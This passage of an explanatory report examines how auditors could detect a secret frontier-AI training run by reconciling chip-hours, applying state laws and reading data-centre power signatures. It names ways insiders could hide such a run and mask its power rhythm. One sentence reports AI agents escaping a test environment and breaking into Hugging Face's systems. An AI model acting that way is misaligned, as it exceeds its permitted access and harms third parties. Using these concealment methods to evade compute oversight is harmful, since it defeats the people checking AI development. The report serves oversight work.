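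The larger fleet is closer to what a leading laboratory now uses. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for about 4 billion chip-hours, roughly what 2 million chips supply in three months. The comparison is rough because the spending covers more than chip rental and Anthropic uses several kinds of chip.

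The auditor can make the run easier to detect by checking more often. A 100-day run of this size occupies about 167,000 chips and uses 9 percent of the larger fleet's available chip-hours over those 100 days, but only 2.5 percent over the year.

The auditor should also count the chips reported as out of service. The calculation leaves out 10 percent of the hours for repairs and maintenance. In the larger fleet, that is 1.75 billion chip-hours a year, enough for four runs costing $1 billion each. Insiders could list working chips as broken and use some of those hours without changing the result.

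The next table uses the smaller fleet again. Suppose the company really used 118 million chip-hours for approved training, 150 million for customers, 80 million for experiments and 400 million for the secret run, and left 40 million idle.

| Where the insiders put the run | Total in the logs, in millions of chip-hours | What the auditor can find evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Inference, 550 | Customer requests that needed 150 |
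| Experiments | Experiments, 480 | Plans and results for 80 |
| Idle | Idle, 440 | Power readings consistent with 40 |
| A code-named training run | Training, 518 | Runs on the board's list that used 118 |
| Nowhere, because they deleted the logs | All uses, 388 | Invoices and serial numbers for 788 |

Experiments are the hardest of these to check. Researchers abandon ideas and throw away results, so even an honest team could not produce evidence for every hour of computing. The auditor can sort the jobs by size, because an experiment rarely needs 100,000 chips for weeks. Insiders could split a hidden training run into shorter jobs, but each job would have to load the partly trained model the previous one saved, and an engineer helping the auditor could follow that chain.

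Some inference also serves no customer. Employees use the company's models, and researchers have models write practice answers for training other models. The auditor therefore needs to decide before starting which hours count as training. If the hours spent generating practice answers were counted as inference, a secret training run that relied heavily on them could look much smaller than it was.

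### From chip-hours to operations

Laws on frontier AI measure training in operations, so the auditor has to convert, by rearranging the formula that gave the cost of a run:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

Chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that peak, perform about 5.8 × 10^26 operations in 400 million chip-hours. In a real check, the auditor would replace the assumed price and speed with the price in the company's contracts and the speed of its actual chips. The table shows how much this could change the result. The H100 is the Nvidia chip in the earlier examples, and the B200 is a newer one with a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at the same numerical precision. All the prices are assumptions.

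| Chip | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $1 billion | Operations at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.00 | 500 million | 7.2 × 10^26 |
| H100 | $2.50 | 400 million | 5.8 × 10^26 |
| H100 | $3.00 | 333 million | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| B200 | $4.00 | 250 million | 8.1 × 10^26 |
| B200 | $6.00 | 167 million | 5.4 × 10^26 |

Every row is well above 10^26 operations, the threshold in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. New York's law also requires more than $100 million in computing costs (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), and a billion-dollar run costs ten times that. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

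A run that only just reached 10^26 operations would be far cheaper than the test case, taking about 69 million H100 chip-hours and costing $174 million. An older estimate, from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) in *Governing Through the Cloud*, is higher, at about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million chip-hours. They assume that the chips achieve 34 percent of their peak speed. With a peak of 10^15 operations per second, about 38,000 chips would be enough, so they were probably assuming a slower chip.

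### Materiality in operations

A materiality threshold that rises with company size makes little sense for a hidden model, which is as dangerous at a large company as at a small one. At $2.50 per chip-hour, OpenAI's estimated materiality threshold of $131 million would pay for about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, slightly less than the legal compute threshold. Microsoft's estimated $6.7 billion would pay for 39 times the legal compute threshold.

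An auditor could instead use 10^26 operations as the threshold at both companies. Large companies would then need very accurate logs. A run of that size takes 8.8 percent of a year's chip-hours in a fleet of 100,000 chips, but only 0.44 percent in a fleet of 2 million. If 1 percent of the larger fleet's hours were unexplained, they would be enough for a run of 2.3 × 10^26 operations. The auditor could not rule out a hidden run above the threshold, even if those hours had only been carelessly labelled.

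Chip-hours are easier to count than operations, since the auditor doesn't need to know how heavily each chip was used. But a B200 can do more computation in one hour than an H100 can in two, so a limit in chip-hours would allow more computation every time the company bought faster chips. Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate operations. One multiplies the hours by the chips' theoretical speed and an assumed utilisation, and the other uses measurements from the chips themselves. An auditor who suspects that someone has altered the measurements can assume the chips ran at full speed, which gives an upper limit on the number of operations they could have performed.

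Insiders might also split the run among several cloud providers, so that no single provider sees a total above the threshold. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total, because a very high rate can reveal part of a large run. An auditor inside the company can simply add up the hours from every provider. As in a financial audit, the auditor would also use a working threshold below the official one, in case several small gaps belong to the same run.

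### Who could do the work

Internal auditors are best placed to start, because their mandate already covers systems and people as well as accounts. Gomez and colleagues list logging and access controls as "system-level" subjects of an internal audit. They expect ordinary IT audit skills to transfer well to these subjects, and they expect auditing them to be less costly and disruptive than testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Matching chip-hours to projects is mostly work of this kind, so a company would not need many people who know both auditing and frontier AI.

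Their report might satisfy the board, but investors and regulators would probably want someone from outside. An accounting firm could offer either of two services under the American profession's standards. In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, the client and the firm settle the exact steps in advance, and the firm reports what it found without giving an opinion. For a hidden run, the steps might be these:

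1. Ask each supplier how many chip-hours it delivered during the quarter, and compare the answers with the scheduler's logs.
2. List every job, or chain of linked jobs, that used more than 10 million chip-hours.
3. Look for each one on the list of training runs in the board's papers.
4. Report every job that is missing from the list, and all the hours that have no label.

The firm could do this without deciding whether Heron was dangerous or whether anyone had done anything wrong. But it would do only what the client had asked, so the audit committee should choose the steps. A chief financial officer who was one of the insiders could choose steps that left out the board's papers.

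The other service is an examination, in which the firm gives an opinion with the same reasonable assurance as a financial audit. Executives might state in writing that a list includes every training run above 10^26 operations that year, and the firm would judge whether the statement was right. An opinion gives readers much more than a list of findings. But the firm would need precise criteria for what counts as a run, when a run begins and whether later training belongs to it, and the accounting profession hasn't established any. The SEC's rule against misleading auditors probably wouldn't cover a voluntary examination, because the rule concerns audits and filings that the law requires.

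A specialist AI auditor would understand the logs better than an accounting firm, but AI auditing is less established as a profession. Brundage and colleagues propose building that profession, and they list "declared vs. logged compute reconciliation" among the records an auditor might ask for. Tracking how a company used its chips, which they call compute accounting, is technically difficult. They expect auditors at the two lower levels of scrutiny to largely trust the company's claims about it, which helps explain why those auditors would miss a hidden run. At the third level, auditors would have detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of where they came from, and would monitor chip use continuously. A sample conclusion at that level is that there were "no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold", but they don't specify the threshold.

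Much of the design comes from financial auditing. A developer's published report on a model corresponds to the financial statements, and its records of how it used its computing are among the internal controls. Auditors state how much assurance they are giving and distinguish mistakes from fraud. A body like the PCAOB inspects the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues also try to avoid repeating finance's failures. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from advising it, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Brundage and colleagues want somebody other than the company to pay the auditor from the third level upwards, which is stricter than the rule for financial audits. They conclude that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. An AI auditor should therefore either say plainly that it isn't looking for deception or get unusually deep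 access, which it would need to search for a hidden run.

| | What the board receives | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | A report with findings | Can compare finance records with engineers' logs | Executives may influence it |
| Accounting firm, agreed procedures | The results of fixed steps, with no opinion | Could start with existing records | Finds only what the steps cover |
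| Accounting firm, examination | An opinion with reasonable assurance | Readers can rely on a clear conclusion | Needs criteria that don't exist yet |
| Specialist AI auditor | A conclusion at a stated level of assurance | Understands the jobs in the logs | Few firms and no regulator |

The most practical arrangement may be for an accounting firm to trace the money and an AI specialist to read the logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest such partnerships, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result.

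Cost is a weak objection for a company this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a few weeks of work at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous work at the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. Even the higher figure is less than one day's spending on the billion-dollar run. These estimates cover a complete safety audit, so matching the hours alone should cost less, although a company with poor logs would also have to pay for better ones.

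### What the state laws cover

From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under the version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the safety duties in one section. These include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and assessing the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The bill doesn't tell the auditor to count chip-hours or obtain a list of training runs.

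Still, an auditor could reasonably ask for both. The plan has to cover the developer's frontier models, and the auditor can't tell whether the company applied it to all of them without knowing how many there are. The bill gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. It also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls and requires audits to be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards. Financial auditors routinely test whether a list is complete, so an AI auditor who accepted the company's list of models without checking it would fall short of ordinary practice. The first auditors may not read the law this way, and a company could argue that they only need to examine the models it has disclosed.

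The other duties would be easier for insiders to avoid. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to outsiders, but the insiders would never release theirs. The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. If nobody outside the secret project knows about the model, there will be no assessment to summarise. The company would then be breaking its own risk plan, but the state would have no sign of it.

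A false statement to the state about catastrophic risk would be a violation, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable. A compliance officer who didn't know about the run might well be acting in good faith, but it is unclear whether the company could use that as a defence when its chief executive knew. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Levi and colleagues, so the largest first fine would equal 0.1 percent of the cost of the run.

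Rules on reporting incidents wouldn't help either, because a secret run that has harmed nobody is not an incident. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that California's definition of an incident is narrow, mainly covering death, injury and catastrophic risk. OpenAI did not have to report a case in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

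Illinois may help most through employees' reports, because it requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel much like California's. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

### Secrets in the logs

Companies guard this kind of information closely. After the Hugging Face break-in, Goyal and colleagues report, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions, agreed in advance by both sides, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. A company that allowed so little access after a public incident is unlikely to volunteer its usage logs when nothing has gone wrong.

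Matching chip-hours requires less information than most safety audits. The auditor needs the size, dates and label of each large job, but not the model's weights, code or training data. Competitors would still like to know how large a company's next model is and when training began. The Illinois bill lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them from copying documents or taking notes. Perhaps the company could then publish only the threshold and whether the auditor had found any run above it that the board didn't know about.

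### Evidence that the company doesn't control

A more serious objection is that the logs come from the people the auditor is checking. Insiders who can relabel a job may also be able to delete its log entry. The auditor therefore needs some evidence from outside the company.

For rented chips, much of the evidence comes from the cloud provider's billing records, which Heim and colleagues judge would be very difficult or impossible for customers to alter. Providers also commonly measure power use and network traffic. These measurements can suggest what kind of job is running, since large training runs keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate and exchange little data with the internet.

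In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that the result may not carry over to a commercial data centre, where hardware and software vary more, and that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high. Customers could also disguise their jobs, though this would probably make the jobs run more slowly.

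When a company runs its own data centre, no separate provider holds records, but an outsider could still measure the electricity it uses. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea in October. In most large training runs, the chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same cycle. Chips that serve customers handle requests arriving at different times, so their power use varies irregularly.

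The beat is not perfectly regular because one slow chip can delay all the others, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data when the operator did nothing to hide them, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

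They also tried eight ways of hiding the beat, but only widely varying the amount of computing between pauses worked well. The strongest form of this hid the training in 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. Some of the rest would probably have gone undetected however long the meter ran. But in a small experiment, a model trained this way needed 93 percent more computing to learn as much. At that rate, insiders would have to spend $1.93 billion to get the result of a billion-dollar run.

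All the detection rates come from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements, but built their own model of how power varies when chips serve customers, and they have not tested the method at a real data centre. They measured what a developer would lose by hiding training on a model with only 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. A large battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the beat, and a company might install one anyway to protect the electricity grid.

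If the results hold up in practice, power readings would be most useful when insiders label the chips as idle or serving customers. An auditor could put a meter on a building that is supposed to only answer customers' requests, and a steady rhythm in its power use would be a good reason to ask questions. It would not be proof, because some ordinary work, such as processing a large batch of requests overnight, can produce a similar pattern. In a building where the company openly trains models, the meter would detect training every day, and the auditor would still have to compare the logs with the board's list to find out whether any run was secret.
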